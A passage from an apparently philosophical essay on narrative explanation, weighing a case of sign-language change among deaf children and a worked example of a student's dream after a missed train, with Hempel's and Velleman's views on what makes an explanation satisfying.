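This is a strong narrative explanation by Farrell's standards. The main events are well documented, and signers from the first group were still alive to show how they signed. The comparison between groups is not an experiment, and people who joined at different times also differ in age and schooling. But by 2004 older signers had spent years among younger ones and had mostly not picked up their way of describing the cat, which suggests the change depended on learning it as a child.

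The researchers also had to know that one sign meant rolling and the other meant going down. If they had recorded only hand movements, they would have seen two movements replace one, but could not have said what the children had separated.

### The story at breakfast

Suppose the student tells her flatmate that two years ago she missed a train, and so missed an interview for a place she badly wanted. She says she has been dreading Thursday this week. She adds that on Monday evening her bag burst open in the street, and that night she dreamed of the platform.

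The missed train seems to be the first relevant cause, because she missed one and her flatmate did not. Its link with the dream is very unstable, since people who have missed a train rarely dream of it on any given night. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a person has this dream on 1 night in 1,000, on 5 in 1,000 when an exam is near, and on 20 in 1,000 if her bag has also burst open that day. The exam and the bag together make the dream twenty times more likely than the missed train alone does, yet on 98 nights in 100 she would still dream something else or nothing. Hempel would not accept this as an explanation, because these events would not have led us to expect the dream. They may still be much of the reason it happened.

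Some parts of the story have better evidence than others. An old email could show that she missed the interview, and the bag is still broken. Nobody knows whether having a bag burst makes people more likely to dream of burst bags, though researchers could find out.

A recording of Monday night alone would leave out the earlier causes. Even a recording of her whole life could not replace the story, because it would also contain her supper, her new shoes and every other train she ever caught. We pick out the interview because we want to know why she dreamed of a train rather than a swimming pool. Someone who asked why she slept so lightly might begin with the supper.

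The story ends when the flatmate says "no wonder you were upset" and both of them feel that the matter is settled. Velleman's warning applies here, because they would have felt the same even if the burst bag had nothing to do with the dream. P.S. was just as satisfied with the chicken shed explanation. If the old email turned out to be an apology from the interviewers for cancelling, and she had caught her train that day, the story would lose its beginning, but she would still have woken up frightened on Tuesday.
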